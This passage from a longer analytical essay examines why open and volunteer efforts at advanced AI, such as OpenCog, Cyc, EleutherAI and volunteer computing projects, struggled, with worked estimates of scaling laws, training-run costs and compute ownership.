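OpenCog asked volunteers for code instead of facts. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, launched it in 2008, and much of the first code came from his company, Novamente. He made the project open so that anyone interested could contribute and many people could examine its design, as with Linux, and because he did not want something as powerful as AGI to belong to one company or government. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) also discusses the risks of openness, since people with bad intentions can use the code too.

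The design's shared memory, the AtomSpace, stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Unlike ConceptNet's, these can carry numbers for how likely something is to be true, how much evidence supports it and how much attention it currently deserves. Several programs work on this memory, including one that draws uncertain conclusions from it. Another, MOSES, searches for useful small programs by varying existing ones and keeping those that score best. A third, ECAN, adjusts the attention numbers so that the reasoning program processes a few relevant items instead of millions. Goertzel expected intelligence to come from these methods helping one another, which he called cognitive synergy.

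That expectation made the work hard to divide among volunteers. They could write the parts separately, but the theory was about what the parts would do together, so a better reasoning program might make no visible difference until the other parts improved too. Raymond had thought that a crowd needs a program that already runs before it can improve it. OpenCog's software ran, but not as a general intelligence, so contributors had no working general intelligence on which to test their changes.

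*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to OpenCog that keeps the main ideas but is mostly rewritten from the ground up. Programs in its new language, MeTTa, are stored in the same network as the knowledge they work on, so one program can inspect and change another. Rewriting the system after fifteen years suggests that much of the earlier code was not worth building on, though starting again also let the team plan for larger networks spread over many machines.

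OpenCog began with little money. Its early support came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Google paid students to work on it in some summers, and grants from Hong Kong followed. In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, which runs an online market for AI services with its own cryptocurrency. SingularityNET's first coin sale raised about $36 million in roughly a minute that December, and the organisation has since paid for much of the work on Hyperon. Part of the project's budget therefore now depends on the cryptocurrency's price, though the code is still open.

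Hyperon is still in development. Goertzel presented it as a practical path to AGI at a conference in Reykjavik in August 2025 (*OpenCog Hyperon*, 2025). A promotional article from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that by then it was supporting pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematics and social robots. None of these projects tests Hyperon in a way that allows comparison with a language model. More recently, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel has been recruiting for a new group. He takes the departure of several senior researchers from leading AI companies as a sign that confidence in the companies' approach is weakening.

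### Cyc, the private project

If openness held these projects back, a private project with the same aim should have done much better. Cyc was close to such a project. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies and moved it to his own company, Cycorp, in 1995. Paid specialists, rather than anonymous visitors, wrote each fact or rule in formal logic, and hundreds of separate reasoning programs drew conclusions from them.

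Lenat planned to have knowledge entered by hand until Cyc knew enough to read and learn for itself, which he at first expected to happen in the mid-1990s. By the early 2020s, Cyc had about 30 million statements, which had taken some 2,000 years of staff time and cost about $200 million, or nearly $7 a statement. The number of statements reaches the lower end of Minsky's range, although a statement in Cyc may not hold as much knowledge as a fact in Minsky's sense, or may hold more. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use. Cycorp found paying customers, but Cyc never began to learn on its own in the way Lenat had planned. *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, an admiring obituary by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, acknowledges that many people who know of the project dismiss it as a failure.

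Cyc had professional authors, one director for nearly forty years and far more money than Open Mind Common Sense, but it missed the same goal. In both projects, people wrote down knowledge as separate statements and a program combined them by explicit rules. This is good evidence that the shared approach was the main reason both failed, so a bigger or better-behaved crowd would probably not have made Open Mind Common Sense succeed.

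The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, however. Cyc was one company, and $200 million over four decades is only about $5 million a year. The company also had to support itself. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, about half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from businesses, and Lenat thought that perhaps half of this funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

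Cyc was partly open. In 2001 Lenat predicted that the public would add 10 million statements in the following year, and in 2002 Cycorp released a small free version, OpenCyc. Its last edition, in 2012, had about 2.1 million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people had mistaken it for the whole of Cyc. Liu and Singh ruled Cyc out for most work with text because translating English into its logic was very difficult and the public could not get its full contents.

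OpenCog is harder to judge than Cyc. It had a different design and, for most of its existence, less money, so Cyc's record does not show whether Goertzel's approach could work. Being open did not attract enough contributors to test the approach, but it may not have kept many away either, since a private company with the same design would still have had to persuade investors that it worked.

To judge how much openness itself hinders a project, one would have to look at open projects that used the approach that succeeded. EleutherAI's volunteers adopted it in 2020, when they set out to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They assembled the training text and wrote the code, but the largest model they trained, in 2022, had 20 billion parameters, and they trained it on processors lent by a cloud company.

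## What the computing costs and who owns it

EleutherAI's volunteers had the text and the code for a model as large as GPT-3, but they never got enough processors to train one. Size mattered because language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing to train them. But the cost of building the most advanced models has risen much faster than the price of chips has fallen.

### Scaling laws

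Developers track the improvement with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that came next and calculates the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it 13.5 per cent would have a loss of about 2.

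Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they had enough text and chose the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a simple rule:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the choice of tokens. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). The rule held while compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million.

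The details of a model's design mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This suggested that a clever design was unlikely to make up for a shortage of processors, although better training methods have since offset part of the need for computing, as a later section explains.

A reduction as small as 11 per cent can correspond to important abilities. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gives an example in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A model that picks "he" or "she" at random will sometimes write that Janelle ate some ice cream because he likes sweet things. Getting every such pronoun right lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, because most characters have nothing to do with pronouns. Early in training, a model gains a lot from learning spelling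 and common words. It learns much later to keep track of who is alive in a story or where an argument is heading, and this improves only a few predictions.

In 2022 DeepMind researchers published a refined rule, called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they trained with it. It includes a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that one version of the published formula was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. The paper's corrected version has a floor of about 1.82 and implies that developers get the most from a given amount of computing with around 20 training tokens per parameter.

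For models of their sizes, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.10 for Pluralis-8B and 1.89 for the largest Llama 3. By this estimate, using 1,400 times as much computing removes nearly three-quarters of the loss above the formula's minimum. These estimates are rough because the two models learned from different text and the largest Llama 3 is far larger than any model used to fit the formula.

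A lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful product. Many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI then used less pre-training compute for GPT-5, whereas each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. Post-training had become more important by then, but it also needs a lot of computing, and the companies' total spending on computing kept rising.

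### The price of one run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, convert training compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum FLOP per second a chip can perform, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying chip speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the FLOP one chip performs in an hour. Denain and Wu assume Nvidia H800 chips, which can perform 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the same as an H100. They also assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

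Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run of known size, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but their makers seldom publish the figures. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had to estimate the figure from Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. The estimate runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

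With 25 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 an hour, a run of Grok 4's size comes to:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 562 million chip-hours

562 million × $2 ≈ $1.1 billion

A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP costs a thousandth of that. It uses somewhat more computing than GPT-3 did, and is about as far below the frontier as the largest pooled run was at the end of 2025.

| | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
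|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 562 million | 562,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $1.1 billion | $1.1 million |
| Cost across the assumed ranges | $0.6 to 2.8 billion | $0.6 to 2.8 million |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 234 days | under 6 hours |
| Time on 4 chips | 16,000 years | 16 years |

The times are calculated as if the work spread perfectly over the chips, which it does not. A 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that a typical academic working on AI could use about four GPUs at once, and that 85 per cent had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. Many of those GPUs are slower than an H800.

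Renting has also become more expensive for small projects. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents rose by 40 per cent in the spring of 2026, and an increase like that raises both totals by the same percentage.

Companies that own their chips pay less than these figures suggest. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a training run as the electricity used plus the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value in a year. This method gives $40 million for GPT-4. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) presents Epoch AI's estimates by the lower-cost method. In these estimates, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

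But an owner has to buy the hardware first. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines used for GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the amount they attribute to the training run itself. The owner can reuse the machines to train later models or serve customers, so buying them may be a good investment for a company that plans to do both. A group that wants to train one model and give it away would have to rent or borrow the machines.

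Free labour would help less with advanced AI than it did with Linux. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including experiments and salaries. Counting their shares in the company, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, and hardware for 47 to 64 per cent. Even if volunteers had done all the research, at least half the cost would have remained.

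### The experiments before the final run

The model a company releases comes from its final training run. Before that run, the company trains many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of text, generates artificial training data, and trains some full models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research spending that went to final runs at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, they compared the spending each disclosed when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 with the cost of training the models it released about three months later.

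| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The exact shares are uncertain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's total comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be close to 12 per cent. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips are idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger part of the FLOP than of the spending. Even so, only a very large error would make final runs the bigger part at any of the three companies.

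Preparation took a smaller share of the computing in earlier projects. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total computing for a model was usually between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. The final run of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022 by an international group of researchers, used 37 per cent of the project's energy. Meta's researchers put the total cost of OPT-175B, their replica of GPT-3, at roughly twice that of its largest run. The BLOOM and OPT-175B figures each cover one project, whereas those for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax include research that may only be useful in later models, so preparation's share has grown less than it appears.

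A non-profit group with $1.1 million could spend it all on one training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it divided the money as the three companies do, it would have about $110,000 to $250,000 left for the final run, enough for a tenth to a quarter of that computing. To do the full run and still spend the same share on preparation as the companies, it would need to raise between $5 million and $12 million.

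A group that puts all its computing into one run has to get its choices right without trying them at full size. It can first train a few small models and use a scaling law to predict how a large one will turn out, but the predictions become less reliable as the difference in computing grows. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much computing as the largest of them. The formula's predictions got worse as that multiple increased. If a group keeps 1 per cent of its computing for a trial run, its main run will use about 100 times as much as the trial.

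When processors fail during training, developers can restart the run from its last saved copy. BLOOM's developers lost one or two of their 384 processors in a typical week. A poor mixture of training text is a much worse problem, because nobody can remove its effects from the weights. If developers notice it only at the end of the run, they are left with a disappointing model and can't afford to train another.

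It makes sense for such a group to copy a recipe that has already worked. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer from publications, rumours or the leading models' outputs can skip much of the expense. One would then expect followers to spend a larger share of their money on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's figure fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Copying also limits the group to what the leaders have already tried and revealed.

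### Growth and ownership

A project with a fixed budget falls behind quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so staying at the frontier costs 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, times as much as the year before. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs. If both trends continued for three years, a group with a fixed yearly budget that started with 1/1,000 of the frontier's compute would end with about 1/38,000, even though its own compute would have roughly tripled.

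Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the 2026 rate, it spends the price of the smaller run in the table, $1.1 million, about every fifteen minutes. Much of the money goes to serving customers rather than training. OpenAI, for example, split its computing about equally between research and customers in 2025.

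Five very large data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The estimate leaves out some owners and converts every chip into H100 equivalents by top speed, which does not always reflect how useful the chip is. New entrants would need a lot of capital to reduce the hyperscalers' share, because a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build.

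OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from the hyperscalers and specialist cloud companies. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without owning chips, but it needs enough money to rent them on a huge scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of one xAI data centre and part of another.

Five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). Later estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) come to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents for the five. That is 38 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch AI thought were probably running, or 51 per cent if new chips took longer to install and only 12 million were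 running.

Enough chips exist outside the five laboratories to train many frontier models, but their owners already use them to select what people see on Instagram, generate video, serve open-weight models and run other companies' software. A public project that wants these chips has to outbid their current users and compete with the leading laboratories, which are short of chips themselves. The hyperscalers expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, and *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that even this would not meet demand.

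*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how an early lead in computing can sustain itself. More computing makes better models, which attract paying customers, whose payments fund more hardware. A group that gives its model away may attract as many users, but those users don't fund its next model.

The large companies' lead in computing may eventually widen more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic have been roughly quadrupling their computing each year, while the world's total has tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20 per cent of the total and keep up those rates reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, chip production would limit their growth. A project with a fixed budget would still fall behind, but more slowly than before.

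### GPT-3 and the shortage of conviction

Money does not fully explain the gap, because training a leading model used to be cheap. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $5 million, by the estimate Branwen used. Governments and large universities regularly spend more than that on scientific equipment, and Google had far more money and processors than OpenAI, but none of them had trained such a model.

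Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". GPT-3 used no secret method. Its design dated from 2018, its training text came mostly from the web, and Kaplan and colleagues had published the scaling laws months earlier. OpenAI had bet that a simple model would keep improving if it grew large enough, and its rivals had not. In Branwen's view, researchers at Google Brain wanted results they could soon put into products. DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with a new algorithm for each piece. Five months after GPT-3's release, nobody else had published a comparable model with even a tenth as many parameters.

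Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar point about neural networks in general. The ideas already existed, he said, and people needed data, computing and the conviction that putting them together would work.

The argument is convincing for Google, which had everything else it needed, but weaker for universities. The successful run cost five million dollars, and a university would have had to commit that money before anyone knew the run would work. It would also have needed a team of engineers and a large block of processors on one network. Governments owned supercomputers but mostly reserved them for physics and other established sciences.

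Organisations that believed in scaling still needed money to pursue it. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. In 2019, a year before GPT-3, it set up a company that could take investors' money because, as Branwen explains, it had no endowment or rich parent company to pay for larger models. EleutherAI's volunteers also believed firmly in scaling and started within months of GPT-3's release, but computing limited them from the beginning because they had to rely on borrowed processors.

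For about two years, the large companies lacked the conviction to train very large models. By May 2022, DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook were all training them, as Branwen noted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), where he expected $10 million training runs to become routine. Meanwhile, hobbyists were struggling to buy even gaming GPUs.

Publicly funded researchers could still match GPT-3's size in 2022. BLOOM, trained on a French public supercomputer, cost about $3 million including experiments. The main training run for Meta's OPT-175B cost about $2 million. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to develop it cost about $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. With salaries, the total for GPT-4 passed $100 million.

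Universities and public research groups, then, were priced out between 2022 and 2023, when the frontier moved from GPT-3 to GPT-4. None of the 2024 models on Epoch AI's list of notable models came from academia. Independent companies reached their own limit soon afterwards. By 2025, every frontier AI company that wasn't a hyperscaler had formed a computing partnership with one, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A rich government could still afford $1.1 billion for a training run the size of Grok 4's, so something other than cost must explain why no state has built a frontier model.

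## Projects that run on donated computers

People who cannot afford to rent processors can ask the public to lend some. Volunteer computing began in 1996 and 1997 with searches for large prime numbers and attempts to break codes, and scientists soon adopted it. It has given some projects as much computing power as a supercomputer at little cost to the organisers, and volunteers have used it to build some of the world's strongest chess programs. Both kinds of project depended on finding work that volunteers' computers could do separately.

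### From work unit to checked result

SETI@home, which opened in May 1999, made the idea famous. Astronomers at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to search recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for signals from other civilisations. The frequency of a signal from a rotating planet would drift at an unknown rate, so their program repeated its analysis for up to 123,000 possible rates.

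Korpela, Anderson and colleagues explain in *SETI@home* (2025) that they split each recording into 256 narrow frequency bands, and each band into 107-second stretches. A source usually took 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so they overlapped neighbouring stretches by about 20 seconds to make sure a signal of that length would fit completely inside at least one. Each piece, called a work unit, contained everything a computer needed to analyse it.

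An early unit held about a million samples of two bits each, or 260 kilobytes, which a dial-up modem could fetch in about a minute. Later units were twice that size, and an ordinary processor typically needed a little over two hours to analyze one. The computer then sent back at most about 30 possible signals. By contrast, the full gradient for a model the size of Pluralis-8B is about 17 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and in standard training, computers exchange gradients at every step.

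In 2005 SETI@home moved to BOINC, free software that David Anderson's team at Berkeley had written so other scientists could run similar projects. In *BOINC* (2019), Anderson describes how the software handles a job. The volunteer's computer contacts a project's server, describes its hardware and requests work. The server chooses jobs that the computer can probably finish in time, and the version of the program that should run fastest on it. The computer downloads the files, runs the job at the lowest priority so the owner hardly notices, and uploads the output. If the output never arrives, the server gives the job to another computer. The usual deadline on Einstein@Home, a BOINC project that looks for pulsars, was two weeks, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013).

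Some results are wrong because a processor has overheated, and some volunteers fake results to climb the rankings. BOINC can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result only if their outputs agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so SETI@home allowed matching results to differ by 0.1 hertz in frequency and 1 per cent in signal strength.

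Running every job twice to check the results wastes half the computing power. BOINC's developers reduced this waste by having the server track each computer's reliability. Once a computer has returned a run of correct results, the server duplicates only an occasional job. This cut SETI@home's overhead to a few per cent.

Anderson recommends volunteer computing for large collections of jobs where the total finished per day matters more than how soon any one job finishes. It is much less suited to jobs that need a lot of memory or communication, and BOINC has no direct support for jobs that depend on each other's results. In ordinary pre-training, every step depends on the one before, so if each of Pluralis-8B's 60,000 steps took two weeks, the run would last 2,300 years.

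For suitable work, donated computers used to save enormous sums. Anderson estimated that a large project cost about $100,000 a year to run and averaged 10^15 FLOP per second. He estimated that the same computing would cost $42 million a year on Amazon's cloud, but he took the cloud's price and speed from a study published in 2010. At $2 an hour each and 25 per cent utilisation, four H100s now provide about 10^15 FLOP per second of the low-precision arithmetic used in AI for $70,000 a year. An H100 is more than ten times slower at the more exact arithmetic that many scientific simulations need, so donated machines can still save scientists money. *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) describes a shift from borrowing processors to puzzles that people solve themselves, as the relative cost of high-performance computing changed.

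### How Folding@home divided a long calculation

Vijay Pande's group at Stanford launched Folding@home in October 2000 to simulate how proteins fold into their working shapes. A simulation moves every atom slightly, recalculates the forces and repeats, so each step depends on the one before, as in AI training. Simulating how even a small protein folds could take one computer thousands of years.

Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, recount how the group got around this. A simple protein spends most of its time unfolded and then folds quickly, with about the same chance of doing so at any moment. Many short simulations can therefore replace a long one. Suppose a protein takes 10,000 nanoseconds to fold on average, and volunteers run 10,000 separate simulations of 20 nanoseconds each:

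expected foldings = 10,000 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 20

The researchers count how many simulations end with a folded protein and use that number to estimate the average folding time. This fails when a protein has to pass through several slow stages, because few short simulations get beyond the first. Even small proteins turned out to have such stages. From 2004 the group used short simulations to map a protein's possible shapes and the probability of moving from one to another, then calculated its long-term behaviour from the map.

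So a calculation that looks impossible to divide may become divisible if researchers find a different way to get the answer. But the simulation researchers had an advantage over model developers because they wanted statistics about many possible paths. Separate simulations can each contribute to those statistics, whereas a training run has to produce a single set of weights.

In February 2020 Folding@home began simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus. It grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, and its servers struggled until technology companies lent more capacity. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) conservatively estimates Folding@home's peak speed at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP per second, five times the peak of the fastest supercomputer of the time. In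 the simulations, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells opened much wider than anyone had seen in experiments. Folding@home's *Project Timeline* reports that laboratory work later confirmed this.

### Chess engines built from volunteers' games

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Early the next year Gary Linscott, a programmer who had worked on the open-source chess engine Stockfish, started Leela Chess Zero to rebuild AlphaZero with volunteers' graphics cards. He adapted code from Leela Zero, a similar project for the board game Go. Leela Zero's volunteers contributed over ten million games between 2017 and 2021, according to *GPT@home*, a report by Gensyn, a company with a stake in decentralised training.

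Leela's neural network takes in a chess position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses these estimates to search ahead, and the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. A volunteer's computer downloads the latest network, plays both sides of a game and uploads the moves, how strongly the search favored each possible move, and the result. The developers' own machines then train the network to predict which moves the search favors and who wins, and the volunteers download the improved version.

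Self-play is easy to split among many computers because each game can be played without information from any other, and games played by a slightly older, weaker network are still useful for training. The network files are also small, since Leela's early networks had only tens of millions of parameters. A program can check from the rules whether the moves were legal and who won. A few bad games do little harm among millions of good ones.

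Playing the games also takes most of the computing. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI processors to play AlphaZero's games and fewer than a hundred newer ones to train its network. Leela's developers could therefore distribute most of the work to volunteers and keep the training in one place. Post-training a language model on graded tasks can be split in a similar way, because separate machines can generate the attempts.

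In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading competition for chess programs. Leela took more than a year to reach that win, while DeepMind had trained AlphaZero to play chess in nine hours. By 2022 Leela's volunteers had contributed more than 1.5 billion games. They had reproduced DeepMind's method with public code and donated hardware, though with a network hundreds of times smaller than even Pluralis-8B.

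Linscott had earlier created Fishtest, which has tested changes to Stockfish on volunteers' computers since 2013. Anyone can propose a change to the engine, but most changes make little difference, and nobody can reliably tell by reading the code whether one helps. So Fishtest runs many games between the new version and the old one, divided among the volunteers' computers.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A gain of 2 Elo points raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50 to about 50.29 per cent. If half the games end in draws, the random error in the average score after N games is about 35 ÷ √N percentage points. Reducing that error to half of the 0.29-percentage-point gain takes about 60,000 games. Fishtest updates its statistics as results arrive and stops a test early if the answer becomes clear.

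Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in the first year of Fishtest and rose to the top of the main rating lists. Volunteers had made it easy to find out which small changes worked, so the improvements accumulated. Fishtest could split the trial of a new idea into 60,000 separate games, but developers of large language models cannot divide their trials this way.

### How much computing volunteers could gather

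Epoch AI used Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's stock of AI chips to estimate how large a training network on the internet could become. The table compares some actual networks with one of the largest AI data centres at the end of 2025. The last column shows how long each would take to do the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's training run if the work divided perfectly.

| Network | FLOP per second | FLOP in 100 days | Time for Grok 4's run |
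|---|---|---|---|
| All BOINC projects, 2018 | 9.3 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^23 | 170 years |
| Templar, late 2025 | 9 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^24 | 18 years |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 | 6.5 years |
| Frontier data centre | 3 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 19 days |

Templar is the network behind the Covenant-72B run. Its figure and the data centre's are estimates of useful speed during training, while Folding@home's is the total speed its volunteers' devices could reach. Zimmerman and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at less than half that total, partly because they counted only devices active within three days and assumed slow hardware. On the other hand, newer graphics cards are much faster at AI arithmetic than at the arithmetic used in simulations.

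At its peak, the largest volunteer project in history had about 1/120 of the computing power of one frontier data centre. If it had sustained that peak for 100 days, it could have done more than half the arithmetic in Meta's largest Llama 3 training run. Volunteers in the numbers seen during the pandemic might therefore have supplied enough arithmetic for a leading model of 2023, but not for one of 2025.

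Most computers have never taken part. Anderson estimated in 2018 that volunteer computing could reach hundreds of exaFLOPS, an exaFLOPS being 10^18 FLOP per second. He started with 2 billion desktop and laptop computers capable of 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second each. Studies suggested that 5 to 10 per cent of people who hear of volunteer computing join, and that their computers are available about 60 per cent of the time:

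2 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^12 × (0.05 to 0.10) × 0.6 = 1.8 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second

That is about as much as the frontier data centre. But it would take 100 to 200 million computers, and BOINC's projects had 700,000 devices at the time. The calculation assumes that every computer owner hears about volunteer computing and that new audiences are as keen to take part as the old ones.

Payment can attract far more equipment than donations have. Epoch AI estimated that the Bitcoin network's machines and buildings were worth about $30 billion, based on the network's total speed and one mining company's costs. That is roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model using about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train models, so the comparison is only about money. Miners bought their machines because the network pays them in a currency they can sell, and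 an AI network would need a similarly dependable source of income.

The world's stock of AI chips is larger still, equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count. The largest data centres each held the equivalent of about 300,000. If 2 per cent of the world's chips were idle and available to one project, they would match one of those data centres. Nobody knows how many are idle for long periods, and the companies that own most of them have little reason to lend them to a competitor.

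Epoch AI concluded from the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The lower figure looks too high for Templar, since Folding@home at its peak was less than three times as fast as Templar. Growth of a hundredfold or more would probably require investment closer to Bitcoin's. Epoch AI expected training over the internet to grow quickly but not to catch up with the frontier before 2030.

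### Why people joined and left

Many people joined Folding@home out of scientific curiosity or because someone close to them had one of the diseases it studied. In 2020 it also gave people who felt helpless something to do about the pandemic. Others enjoyed competing, since SETI@home and Folding@home gave points for completed work and ranked individuals and teams. Some SETI@home volunteers bought computers with several graphics cards to move up the rankings. A small number of enthusiasts can evidently supply a large share of a project's computing. In January 2026 a Folding@home team with only about 40 active members ranked sixth or seventh in the world for daily output, according to its forum thread, *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*.

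BOINC's developers found that points also made volunteers reluctant to join a new project, where they would start from zero. The developers therefore introduced a combined score across projects. Volunteers still had to pay for their own hardware and electricity, although some newer networks pay contributors in cryptocurrency.

SETI@home reached about a million active participants during a year of worldwide news coverage, then declined when the coverage stopped. BOINC's projects together had only about 200,000 volunteers by 2018. Anderson thought that having so many separate projects confused the public, and that scientists hesitated to set up new ones without knowing whether anyone would join. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own version of the software, but none brought a large, lasting increase in volunteers. Rosetta@home, which also studies proteins, has had almost 1.4 million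 users since 2005, but fewer than 12,000 are still active.

Between 2006 and 2020 the number of computers working for SETI@home fell from 350,000 to 140,000, but better hardware raised their combined speed from about 100 to 600 trillion FLOP per second. Their speed grew by about 14 per cent a year, far slower than the growth in computing for frontier models. SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020. Korpela and colleagues estimate that its volunteers contributed roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP in all, slightly more than the training run that would cost $1.1 million on rented H800s.

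## Training one model across the internet

A volunteer's computer could work on a SETI@home recording for hours without needing anything from the other volunteers. Computers that train one model together can't do this, because each training step starts from weights that depend on every computer's results from the previous step. Several groups have still trained language models over the internet on machines in different countries, by having the machines exchange results less often or in much smaller messages. Each method requires some extra computing or lowers the model's quality somewhat.

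### Why the machines wait for each other

In standard training, the machines average their gradients at every step, and none can update its weights until the average arrives, so each step takes as long as the slowest machine needs. Data centres keep the wait short because their machines are nearly identical and are linked at tens of gigabytes per second. Even in a data centre, failures interrupted the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to Avraham and colleagues. Meta's engineers could restart from a saved copy because the company controlled all 16,384 processors. On a volunteer network, machines may leave every few minutes, and a run that stopped each time would make little progress.

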